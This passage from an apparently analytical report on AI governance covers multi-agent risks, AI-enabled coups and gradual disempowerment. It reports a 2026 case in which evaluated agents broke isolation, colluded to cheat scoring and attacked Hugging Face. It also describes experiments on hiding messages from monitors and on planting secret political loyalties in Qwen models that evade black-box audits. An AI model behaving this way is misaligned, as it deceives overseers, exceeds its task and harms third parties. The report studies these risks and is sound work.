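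*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. It counts a system as unsafe if any of its agents tries to run a program on a forbidden list. The proof constructs two families of agents, α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on, and β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on. Each agent is safe on every input when it works alone, but αᵢ and βⱼ together are unsafe exactly when i = j. With 100 agents in each family, 100 of the 10,000 possible α–β pairs are unsafe. The proof does not show how often this happens with ordinary software.

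*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) surveys experiments of this kind, including the one by Shen and colleagues, and notes that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of the harm may therefore come from flaws that better tests of single agents would find. The escalation game does not depend on such flaws, but it is a theoretical model rather than an observation of real systems.

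### The Hugging Face incident

In the cyber evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

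An unintended fault in the evaluation made many of the agents' tasks impossible, which gave those agents a common interest in finding a way to cheat. They divided up the work, with one agent giving out about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. The group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone, so a capability test of a single agent would have underestimated the capabilities of the group OpenAI was running.

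The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without anyone designing them to do so. It fits Hammond and colleagues' idea of collusion, which includes unwanted cooperation between agents with compatible aims. But it provides very little evidence about conflict between rival systems, because one company ran all the agents, their aims were similar, and none served a competing owner.

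It is also a poor example of faultless agents that cause harm only as a group, because agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, misbehaved often in OpenAI's later simulation of the evaluation, so more realistic tests of individual models might have revealed part of the problem in time.

METR's numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and knew that their data missed a small part of the activity.

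### Scoring the Singapore documents

In their 2026 research agenda, Casper and Mindermann list multi-agent red-teaming, in which testers attack several agents that work together. They also call for ways to monitor collections of deployed agents in order to detect and stop coordinated misuse campaigns. These are research priorities and receive a coverage score of 2.

The companion report on AI agents goes further with its sixth principle, multi-agent stability, which is the ability of a system to withstand failures caused by interaction, such as feedback loops and errors that spread between agents. Under its guidance, agent developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and should model how errors could spread. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, should test for behaviour that emerges from interaction "even if agents have been individually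 evaluated as safe for deployment".

That instruction names an actor and an action, so it scores 3 for a group of agents run by one organisation. The companion report still scores only 2 for agents with different owners, because it lists work across company boundaries, such as testing across deployments that share models or infrastructure, under "shared responsibilities" and puts no particular company or authority in charge. A more generous scorer could give the whole scenario a 3, but the deployers' tests would not interrupt an escalation between two states or a price rise across two competing firms.

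The examples that accompany the principle have the same limit. Anthropic restricts how far its agents can pass tasks on to other agents and how many can run at once in a session. Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own operating-system kernel, so one failure cannot bring down other agents on the same machine. A security guide for agentic applications recommends a fixed cap on the damage any one fault can do. These measures help a company control its own agents, but they would not help in the escalation game, where both agents work as their owners intended.

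Casper and Mindermann call multi-agent stability one of the most recently developed principles in the governance of AI agents and describe multi-agent practice as an area of ongoing research. Official bodies are also looking at the problem. The American standards agency NIST treats threats from interacting agents as a separate kind of risk, Singapore's model framework warns of cascading effects, and a report from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists overloaded resources and deadlock between conflicting agents.

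### Why a threshold has nothing to hold

Of the five conditions for a workable threshold, a bounded object is the hardest to meet. In the escalation game, the pair of agents causes the harm, and nobody owns the pair. Each state can examine its own agent but would hardly let its rival examine it. Even among cooperative companies, the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and updating one agent means retesting 19 pairs.

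The other conditions are also hard to meet. Simulations could provide an advance indicator, but in the German petrol market the clearest sign of trouble was a rise in margins, which appeared only when customers were already paying more. Changing costs make it hard to draw a line between a collusive price and a merely high one. A national regulator could act as gatekeeper for firms in its own country, but rival states have no such authority above them.

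Holding back only one of the agents can leave its owner worse off. If A alone withdraws its agent's power to escalate, A's result falls from 1 to 0 while B's rises from 1 to 4. In a conflict, then, a hold works only if both sides apply it. By contrast, a developer that delays a single dangerous model makes the public safer and loses mostly money and time.

A threshold is much more promising when one company runs all the agents. OpenAI could treat its 1,200 agents as one system, test them together and switch them off, although it would still be judging its own system.

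### Identity and protocols

An agent ID would let people, companies and other agents see which agent they are dealing with and, ideally, who is responsible for it. Casper and Mindermann want infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents and make their actions traceable. Investigators could then see that several suspicious trades came from the same owner, and a bank could refuse to deal with an agent that has no ID. Such refusals matter most for open-weight models, because no one can force a person who runs a private copy to register it. But detailed records of what agents do also reveal a lot about the people they act for.

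Identifying AI systems helps less against conflict. Two states in a border dispute already know who their rival is, and this doesn't change the payoffs. Identification would help mainly by showing who had broken an agreement.

Interaction protocols are common rules for how agents communicate and interact. They would probably solve cases like the two driving models, which needed only a shared rule about which way to move. Protocols could also let agents undo an action, which would have preserved peace after an accident in the repeated escalation game. Financial markets offer some tested ideas, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Research also suggests that larger minimum price steps can make it harder for trading algorithms to collude.

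A channel that helps agents coordinate can also help them collude. Requiring agents to communicate in plain language, so that people can read along, gives only partial protection. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked models to hide messages in innocent-looking text while another model watched for them. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, so newer models may well do better.

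Companies have good commercial reasons to build protocols that make their agents more useful, but weaker reasons to pay for monitoring and incident reporting, which mostly benefit others. Hammond and colleagues therefore think government support for monitoring and reporting may be justified.

### Testing whole populations

If the danger lies in how agents interact, testers have to observe them together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes three levels of interaction. At the first, two or a few agents gradually influence each other's behaviour. At the second, groups form coalitions or become polarised. At the third, a disturbance spreads through the whole population. A test with two agents could miss everything at the last two levels. According to Casper and Mindermann, Microsoft has already tested large networks of agents and found risks that appear only in such networks, such as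 false information that grows as agents pass it on.

Such tests are less reliable than a test of one model because the testers must guess which agents will meet, in what numbers and with what goals. If they guess wrong, a dangerous population can look safe. *Pandora's Toolbox* shows that a complete check is possible in principle if every agent has limited memory and running time, but in the worst case it could take Nⁿ steps, where n is the number of agents and N depends on those limits. If N were 1,000, checking two agents could take a million steps and checking ten could take 10³⁰, so in practice testers can only check a sample of the possible interactions.

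Competing companies are also reluctant to expose unreleased agents to one another. A neutral public institute could run the tests, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments do this through their AI safety institutes. This measure is closer to becoming a commitment than any other for civilian agents. A sentence like "Before release, developers of trading agents should submit them to their national AI institute for joint tests with competitors' agents" would score a 3.

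### Agreements between states on military systems

A binding agreement between states could change the escalation game. Suppose a state that escalates is caught with probability q and then loses c points. Holding back is the better choice whenever qc is greater than 1, whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of just over 2 points is enough, but if they catch only one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 points, which is more than any state could gain or lose in the dispute. An agreement between rivals therefore needs good verification, which is much harder for software than for missiles.

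Negotiators have made limited progress on lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on these weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called at the UN General Assembly a month earlier for negotiations on an instrument. Government experts will recommend whether the result should be binding.

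The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a new rule. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports.

Even a strict treaty on these weapons would cover only part of the danger. The talks concern machines that select and attack targets, while the models in Payne's experiment played leaders who decided how far to escalate. An AI adviser that recommends escalation to a general could fall outside the treaty. American legislators have proposed a separate rule that would require human oversight of nuclear decisions. Human control would give leaders time to recognise an accident or call the other side, but a leader who faced the payoffs in the table would still have a reason to escalate. An agreement could remove that reason only if it bound both rivals,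 and some of the strongest military powers are not yet willing to be bound.

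## The use of AI by a few people to take power

The talks on autonomous weapons concern machines that attack a foreign enemy. A leader could also use such machines at home, where a treaty between states would offer little protection.

Anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers to occupy the television station, officials to pass on orders, and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do this work instead, allowing a very small group or even one person to take over an established democracy. It describes three routes: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest models.

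### How AI could remove the need for helpers

In the open version, a head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that follow that person's orders. Suppose an illegal order takes 20 people to carry out, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If 20 copies of one AI system do the work instead, they will probably all respond the same way. If that system has a 20% chance of refusing, all 20 copies would then obey about 80% of the time. Soldiers don't actually decide independently, because each watches what the others do, but a leader still has to persuade or frighten many people.

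A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of one person or group while appearing to work normally. The head of an AI company might plant such a loyalty, as might an official or an employee with access to the training process. A fleet of autonomous drones could pass an army's tests and, once deployed, turn on the government at a signal from the company's head. If developers use a disloyal model to help build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on.

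A few people with exclusive access to the best models could use them for cyberattacks, weapons design, strategy or persuasion before anyone else can defend against these uses, even if the models are not loyal to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the use of AI inside the companies that develop it, warns that these companies may gain abilities traditionally associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks. The opportunity already exists in a mild form, because developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight, as Casper and Mindermann report.

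On all three routes, the AI may do exactly what its controller wants. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse in general can begin with a system that works as intended. Better alignment with the user's wishes therefore doesn't protect against a dangerous user.

A coup attempt could also make an AI takeover easier. An online forum comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself.

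### Sudden seizure and slow concentration

"Power concentration" can mean a sudden, illegal seizure of power or a slow build-up of market share, wealth and political influence that need not break any law. These call for different measures. A constitutional court might stop a coup and a competition authority might limit a company's market share, but neither has reason to act in the other case.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers both. Automated armies could make coups more likely, and a country or company with a small economic lead could turn it into lasting dominance. The argument about economic leads depends on how growth behaves. Suppose A and B follow the same path, with A one year ahead. If both grow by 5% a year, A always stays 5% larger. But suppose that growth keeps accelerating, so that B's output in year t is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date at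 which the formula would reach infinity. A's output is then proportional to 1/(T − t − 1), and

A's output / B's output = (T − t) / (T − t − 1).

Ten years before T, A is 11% larger than B. Three years before T it is 50% larger, and two years before it is twice as large, although B has followed the same path. No real economy could follow this formula all the way to T. The example shows only that a lead that would stay modest under ordinary growth could become decisive if AI made growth accelerate for long enough.

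*AI Behind Closed Doors* also describes how a company's leaders could gain power without anyone planning a takeover. If a government comes to depend on the company's AI for critical strategic operations, and the company is the only supplier, its leaders could acquire a veto over public policy.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats power concentration mainly as a slow process. It classes this as a systemic risk, which emerges as fewer actors come to control AI and doesn't require any single system to behave badly. The paper also distinguishes recoverable disasters from permanent ones. If an authoritarian government uses AI surveillance to control hundreds of millions of people, the disaster is recoverable if people can eventually remove the government, but permanent if the regime is stable and nobody can remove it. A slow concentration of power may be irreversible even if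 a sudden coup could be reversed.

### What the documents contain

The consensus documents contain little about a seizure of power by people. They pay slightly more attention to markets:

| Family | Closest passage | Sudden seizure | Slow concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code | Threats to democratic values, among other risks | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Summit declarations | Paris: "avoiding market concentration" | 0 | 1 |
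| Company commitments | Safeguards against insider threats | 0 | 0 |
| IDAIS statements | Beijing: a red line for AI systems that seek power | 0 | 0 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Concentration of power, in the minister's foreword | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Singapore agendas | Market concentration, as a topic for field studies | 0, outside scope | 2 |

The Paris statement comes closest to an international commitment on slow concentration. It includes avoiding market concentration among its priorities for encouraging innovation, but it does not make a competition authority or anyone else responsible for this, so it scores 1. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, did not sign it.

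The Beijing red line is less relevant here than it looks, because it is meant to stop AI systems from unduly increasing their own power. A model that followed a president's orders to help cancel an election would not cross that line on a literal reading.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gets a range of scores up to its maximum of 2, because its headings and foreword don't give enough information for a single score. Bengio's co-authors on the report include a T. Davidson and an R. Hadshar, who almost certainly co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the team probably knew the argument even though the report has no section on the subject.

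The 2026 Singapore agenda lists market concentration, between inequality and misinformation, among the subjects for studies of AI's real-world effects. This earns a 2, although a strict scorer might give a 1 because the mention is only two words in a list. Casper and Mindermann also warn that some models could concentrate large amounts of power if developers kept the weights closed. None of the policy areas they use to group their priorities concerns people seizing power. When they cite *AI Behind Closed Doors* on the importance of internal use, they emphasise the danger of losing control over AI and leave out the work's discussion of coups.

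### Incidental coverage

Outside audits could expose a planted loyalty. The secure facilities that Casper and Mindermann propose would help, because a developer who doesn't know which tests an auditor will run cannot train the model to pass them. But an audit of the model would not detect exclusive access or an openly loyal workforce. To find those, an auditor would need to know who can use the model and for what purposes, and who can change its instructions. Casper and Mindermann want more study of how organisations manage risk, including insider threats, but report that audits of whole organisations are still uncommon.

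At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to invest in safeguards against insider threats, mainly to protect unreleased weights. Strict access controls could stop an engineer from stealing a model or secretly retraining it, but they would do much less to stop the executive who decides who gets access.

Of the measures aimed at other threats, rules on companies' internal use of AI are the most promising for covering this one too. Casper and Mindermann suggest, as a research priority, secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities see more of how companies internally use advanced systems that reach a regulatory threshold. They are mainly concerned with automated AI research and loss of control, but the same records might show that a few executives were running thousands of agents on a political campaign or a cyber operation. This would help only if the authority receiving the records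 was independent of the people involved.

The shared measures do not include whistleblower protection. Casper and Mindermann call for clear processes inside organisations for escalating concerns, which work well when a junior employee finds a fault and senior managers want to fix it. If the senior managers are the problem, the employee needs a safe way to tell a regulator, a legislature or the press. Automation also makes whistleblowing a weaker safeguard, because each job AI takes over removes someone who might have reported a crime.

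### Why the usual checkpoint fails

Of the five conditions for a workable threshold, this scenario most clearly violates the requirement for an independent gatekeeper, because the people who might seize power could be running the company that judges the model or the government that supervises it. A corrupt gatekeeper could also abuse a safety rule, for example by declaring a competitor's model too dangerous to release.

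Auditors can examine a model with a planted loyalty because it is a single, bounded object. Testing a single file would not reveal a loyal workforce, which is an entire institution, or exclusive access, which is a difference between what one group can use and what everyone else can.

An outside body could track some advance indicators: how many months a company uses a model before others have an equivalent, how many people can use it without safeguards, and what share of a military's command posts AI has taken over. These indicators measure opportunity but not intent, because a small team with unrestricted access may be planning a coup or doing ordinary safety tests.

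A ban on helping with coups is also hard to define, because two people may both claim to be the lawful president. People could agree more easily on a limit that does not depend on who is right, such as "no single person may authorise a change to the instructions of an armed system". This limit would still need exceptions for emergencies, when a coup is most likely.

Delaying a model's release may increase this risk. A delay keeps the model from terrorists who would misuse it, but if the danger is the company's own leadership, the delay leaves the model with the people who might misuse it and keeps it from everyone who might resist them. The harm could also occur before any release, in which case a check at release would not prevent it.

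### How safety measures can concentrate power

Staged access, secrecy and licensing reduce the number of people who can use a strong model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, it reserved most of the model's ability to write attacks for vetted security professionals. The restriction probably protected many organisations, but it also gave one company the power to decide whose experts could use the model's full abilities.

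Secrecy makes model weights harder to steal, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a company's staff do with them. Licensing favours large companies because they can more easily pay for the tests, lawyers and security it requires. Smaller competitors may give up, leaving the government with fewer suppliers, each with more influence over it.

Releasing strong models widely, the obvious response, would spread knowledge more than power. Casper and Mindermann count the dispersal of power among the benefits of open weights, but someone with a data centre could run millions of copies of a model that an ordinary citizen could barely run once. The release would also arm criminals and could not be reversed.

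The choice between restricting and spreading access to AI models is less stark than it looks, because the danger of misuse grows with the number of people who have a model, while the danger of domination depends on how far one group is ahead of its strongest rivals. If each holder of a model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5% a year with five holders and almost 100% with 10,000. Five holders with different interests could already prevent any one of them from having a monopoly, so most of the protection against domination might come from the first few additional holders, if they really were independent.

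Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose something similar, with access for multiple stakeholders rather than everyone. Developers could keep the weights secure while letting several institutions use the model through an interface. They could also publish the rules the model follows and report who has special access, since neither requires publishing anything that helps a criminal build a weapon.

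Casper and Mindermann want to develop chip mechanisms that could also help a legislature check whether a company had a large undeclared operation. However, their privacy protections would hide what was being computed unless the user chose to share a statement about it. People plotting to take power would not share one voluntarily, so disclosure would have to be compulsory for the largest users.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

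Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted loyalties in test models to find out how well auditors could detect them. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, for example through sabotage or political violence, when doing so would benefit a particular politician. Otherwise, the models were meant to behave like normal assistants.

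The training data contained about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the model encouraged violence for the chosen politician. In others, which were similar but involved a different politician or a harmless user, it refused. The finished models showed the behaviour in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Training on the refusals made the loyalty more selective, with the behaviour appearing in 2.5% or fewer of similar conversations without the trigger, compared with 22% for a model trained without the refusals.

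The auditors then used "black-box" methods, which means that they could talk to the models but not look inside them. They asked directly about hidden loyalties, wrote the beginning of an incriminating answer for the model to complete, or let the model write both sides of a conversation. An automated auditor called Petri also tested the models. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew:

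| What the auditors knew | Result |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives or loyalties | The direct methods detected nothing |
| Also the situation that triggers the behaviour | The direct methods still detected nothing |
| The politician, but not the situation | Each direct method succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts |
| Both | The behaviour often appeared, but some models without a planted loyalty seemed loyal too |

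The auditors made only 30 attempts with each method per model at each level of knowledge, so zero successes in one set of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The results together are much stronger evidence, because the auditors made 1,800 attempts across the three main models, the comparison model, five methods and three levels of knowledge, and none succeeded.

An auditor who already suspects someone can easily find apparent proof, which creates a risk of false accusations. When auditors knew everything, Petri drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models, but the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits when nobody had planted a loyalty in it.

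Checks of the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another language model a random sample of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each was. The model identified planted examples even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, although its precision fell as they became rarer.

A sample that small contains about three planted examples on average and has about a 4% chance of containing none. Real training sets are vastly larger. Lamerton and Roger cite a study by Souly and colleagues, in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A random sample of a web-scale dataset would almost certainly miss 250 documents, so auditors would have to scan the whole dataset. They would also have to know that the developer had handed over all of it, which is doubtful if the developer's management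 planted the loyalty.

Auditors who can look inside a model may do better. Lamerton and Roger describe earlier work in which Marks and colleagues recovered some hidden objectives by examining a model's internal representations. Direct questions under realistic conditions never revealed them. Another team detected one kind of hidden behaviour with simple measurements of a model's internal activity, but nobody knows whether this would work if the developer had trained the model to resist them.

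The Qwen experiment used fairly small models that had one narrow loyalty and only gave advice to users. A loyalty that affected many decisions might leave more traces, but a more capable model might hide it better. For now, a black-box audit that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. A useful rule would require developers of military AI to give auditors the full training data, a secure record of every later change, and access to the model's internals.

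### Models that refuse unlawful orders

A model that refuses to help with a coup would restore part of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. Developers already publish documents that define how their models should behave, sometimes called constitutions, and Casper and Mindermann describe research on aligning models with the law. A published rule that a model must not help anyone evade constitutional limits would also let employees and auditors recognise a secret exception to it.

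Users can hide an unlawful plan by splitting it into harmless tasks. One AI agent could list senior officers, another could rearrange their holidays, and a third could schedule maintenance for the parliament's communications. Each request would look like routine administration, and a model would have reason to refuse only if it had access to the whole plan.

Insiders may also be able to avoid refusals altogether by using "helpful-only" models, which are versions without refusal training. Researchers test these versions because safeguards might hide dangerous abilities. This is good practice, but it means that a model that refuses nothing may exist within the company. Developers could require two people from different departments to approve each use, keep records that neither can delete, and ban the use of such models for anything except testing.

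The law may be in dispute. A leader who controls the legislature can make a seizure of power legal before ordering it, and one who controls the courts can have it ruled legal afterwards. If the model relied on its own judgement of legitimacy rather than the law, its developer would gain great influence over constitutional crises. Many voters would object to a foreign company deciding, through its model, when their army should obey their president.

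A modest version might avoid some of these problems. In a disputed case, the model could stop and require approval from several office-holders, such as a court and a legislative committee. It would need to stop for both sides, since a model that blocked only one side's orders would help the other side win. Stopping is also risky, because an enemy or a criminal could exploit a false alarm to disable a country's defences.

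### Shared access for several branches of government

If only the executive has advanced AI, it can search records and draft orders and legal arguments faster than a court or parliament can review them. Giving the other branches comparable systems would help them keep up. A parliamentary committee could use AI to find an illegal programme in thousands of pages of spending records, and an electoral commission could use it to check a claim of fraud before troops acted on it.

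Equal access to a model would not give the branches of government equal power. A court may write a well-reasoned judgment and still be unable to enforce it if an automated army obeys only the president. Shared access also works poorly when one party controls every branch. Opposition parties, regional governments or independent auditors might then need access too, and each additional user increases the risk of a leak.

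The supplier matters as much as the number of users. If all branches of government rent the same model from one company, a secret loyalty in that model could affect all of them at once, and the company could cut them off. Separate suppliers, or copies on computers that each branch controls, would reduce this risk. With its own copy, each branch would have to protect the model's weights as well as a major company does, which few parliaments could do today.

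### Limits on how governments use AI

Governments could keep people in jobs where refusing an order matters. A law might let AI repair military vehicles and analyse satellite images but require human officers at several levels to approve the use of force against citizens. It could also ban AI systems designed to obey one named leader rather than an office with legal duties.

*AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Relying on more suppliers raises the chance that at least one has planted a secret loyalty in its AI. If the chance is 10% for each supplier, it is 27% for a military that relies on three. But the disloyal system would control only part of the forces, and the rest could resist. Using several suppliers therefore makes a failed attempt more likely and complete control less likely, provided that no single system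 commands the others.

Such limits also have a defensive purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated military could not only disable it but also give the attackers control of its weapons. A general who does not fear a coup by the current president may still want human officers and separate systems to protect against foreign hackers.

Rivalry between states will make these limits hard to keep. If human approval slows an army down, its commanders will ask for exceptions, and each exception may be reasonable in wartime. The government also writes its own rules. Limits on its use of AI will probably last longer if a court or legislature can inspect the systems and if no leader can change the rules alone.

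### Doubts about the scenario

Taking power openly would require AI and robots that can replace most of a country's soldiers and officials. Governments replace equipment slowly, and citizens would see much of the change coming. They might vote out a leader who dismissed the officer corps, or strike before the new systems could run the economy. Using AI with a hidden loyalty, or having exclusive access to AI, requires less visible preparation, but someone would still have to turn an advantage in planning or hacking into control of a country.

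The exclusive lead may also be short. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by a year at most, so a company would have little time to overcome a state. This doubt is weaker if AI greatly accelerates AI research, because a lead of a few months could then mean a large gap in ability. It is also weaker if a small group controls most of the computing power, since competitors with equally good models might still be unable to run as many copies.

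AI could make it easier to hold power, even though soldiers' refusal to obey has never been a reliable check. Many coups have succeeded with human soldiers, and dictators have long recruited guards from groups that depend on their rule. But a dictator still has to pay human guards, watch them and worry that they will support a rival. A perfectly obedient automated guard would remove those constraints, and the dictator could pass it on to an heir.

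People who use AI to seize power must trust it with their lives. If developers cannot reliably verify that a model is loyal to the public, plotters may be equally unable to verify that it is loyal to them. That uncertainty could deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead, with the added danger that nobody ends up in control.

AI could also strengthen the opponents of a coup. Journalists could use it to analyse leaked documents, and courts could use it to respond to illegal orders within minutes. How much it helped them would depend on their access to good models and computers when the crisis began. If a few companies had already gradually gained control of those resources, a sudden seizure of power would be easier.

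The evidence so far supports individual steps of the scenario better than the whole. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own argument. The experiments by Lamerton and Roger show that someone can give a model a loyalty that common audits miss, but they did not test whether such a model could defeat an army. The high severity rating for power centralization in the Delphi survey cannot supply the missing evidence, because that category is much broader than coups. An estimate for coups alone would require a narrower question, with separate answers for a successful seizure of power and for one that its victims could never reverse.

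## Gradual loss of human influence to AI

People could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tries to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many ordinary decisions to use AI instead of people could add up to this loss, even without a sudden jump in AI abilities or an AI system that seeks power. They expect the loss to be global and permanent, and think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

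### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want, partly because of deliberate actions such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems cannot work without people. A company needs staff and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs someone to believe it and pass it on. People therefore have influence even when they make no effort to use it. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

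If AI removes the need for people, they lose much of this influence too. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The two are linked because most people spend what they earn. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex work, but AI may do that work too. A firm that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to one that didn't. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few such costs for AI. The expectation of automation also gives students and employers less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people adds another reason to use AI.

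Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, thanks to shares or state benefits, but AI systems direct more and more of the spending and investment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks wealthy.

Cultural harm has been limited because ideas need people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read texts could keep such an ideology going even if few people believed it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a small early example. In 2023, it sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data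 of later models. Even models from other companies could then behave the same way after a few lines of prompting.

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, administration and security. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. If AI replaced the officials and soldiers who can now refuse orders, a government would lose less by ignoring the public, even if nobody in it planned to seize power.

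### The comparison with states that live on resource rents

A rentier state gets much of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, and rulers can use the resource income to keep elites and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that profits from AI could have the same effects as oil income.

In an invented example, a government has an income of 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work. If a quarter of workers strike or refuse to pay, it loses 20 and probably has to negotiate. Later, AI companies provide 90 of the 100 and workers only 10. The government now loses only 2.5 from the same protest and can wait for it to end.

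The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people as police, soldiers and clerks, and AI might replace them too. But oil does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while the state still needs its citizens may last long after that need ends, so the best time to strengthen them is before large-scale automation.

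### How correcting one system can weaken another

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their living, so it would gain economic power over them just as it lost its reason to listen to them. A state that regulated AI-made culture to protect citizens would likewise gain power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave it more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

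Influence in one part of society, such as the economy, also brings influence over others, such as law and culture, whether or not this serves people. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same, and the laws they obtained would increase their profits further.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

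An AI system is aligned with its users if it does what they want. Some critics argue that this kind of alignment is enough to prevent people from gradually losing influence to AI. In their view, trustworthy AI advisers would warn people that they were losing influence and suggest what to do, so anyone who ended up powerless would have had a badly aligned adviser.

However, a warning does not remove the pressure to compete. Suppose a company's directors ask an AI adviser whether to automate half of its jobs. The adviser may correctly predict that if every company does this, consumers will lose income and politicians will lose interest in voters. It may still recommend automation, because a company that held back alone would go bankrupt without changing the outcome. People can also want incompatible things. Someone who wants a quiet life now and a say in politics later may tell the adviser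 to stop raising the subject, and an obedient adviser would stop.

Still, the objection has some merit, because good advisers could also help people bargain. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Whether aligned AI prevents the loss of human influence then depends on whether people can turn shared warnings into agreements that bind their competitors.

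Another objection to the scenario is that shareholders would not let their companies act against them, so power would pass to a few rich people and not to AI. Kulveit and colleagues point to English landowners, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But this example shows only that one group of people can lose power to another. The claim that the few remaining owners would also lose power to AI is the least developed part of their case.

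### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the more sociological criticism that gradual scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers. In his reading, every feedback in these scenarios makes the danger worse. People have fought changes that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters used a union dispute in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them to organise.

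Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of employment protection, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and China's government can control deployment more tightly. His "social singularity" is a political break that comes before the technical one, when people expect overwhelmingly powerful AI and change how AI develops by acting on that expectation.

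This is a good argument against treating the loss of influence as inevitable, but it is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, redistribution and regulation and believe that people can still intervene. The historical cases support both sides. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance should therefore be most effective early, when AI has replaced few people, but fewer people see a reason to resist then. Differences between countries may not last either, if those that keep people in charge fall behind economically.

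Jedlička allows that the gradual loss of influence could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order. His mechanisms make the future harder to predict, but he assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, so a government cannot use his critique to decide how much of the danger to discount.

### Evidence from jobs

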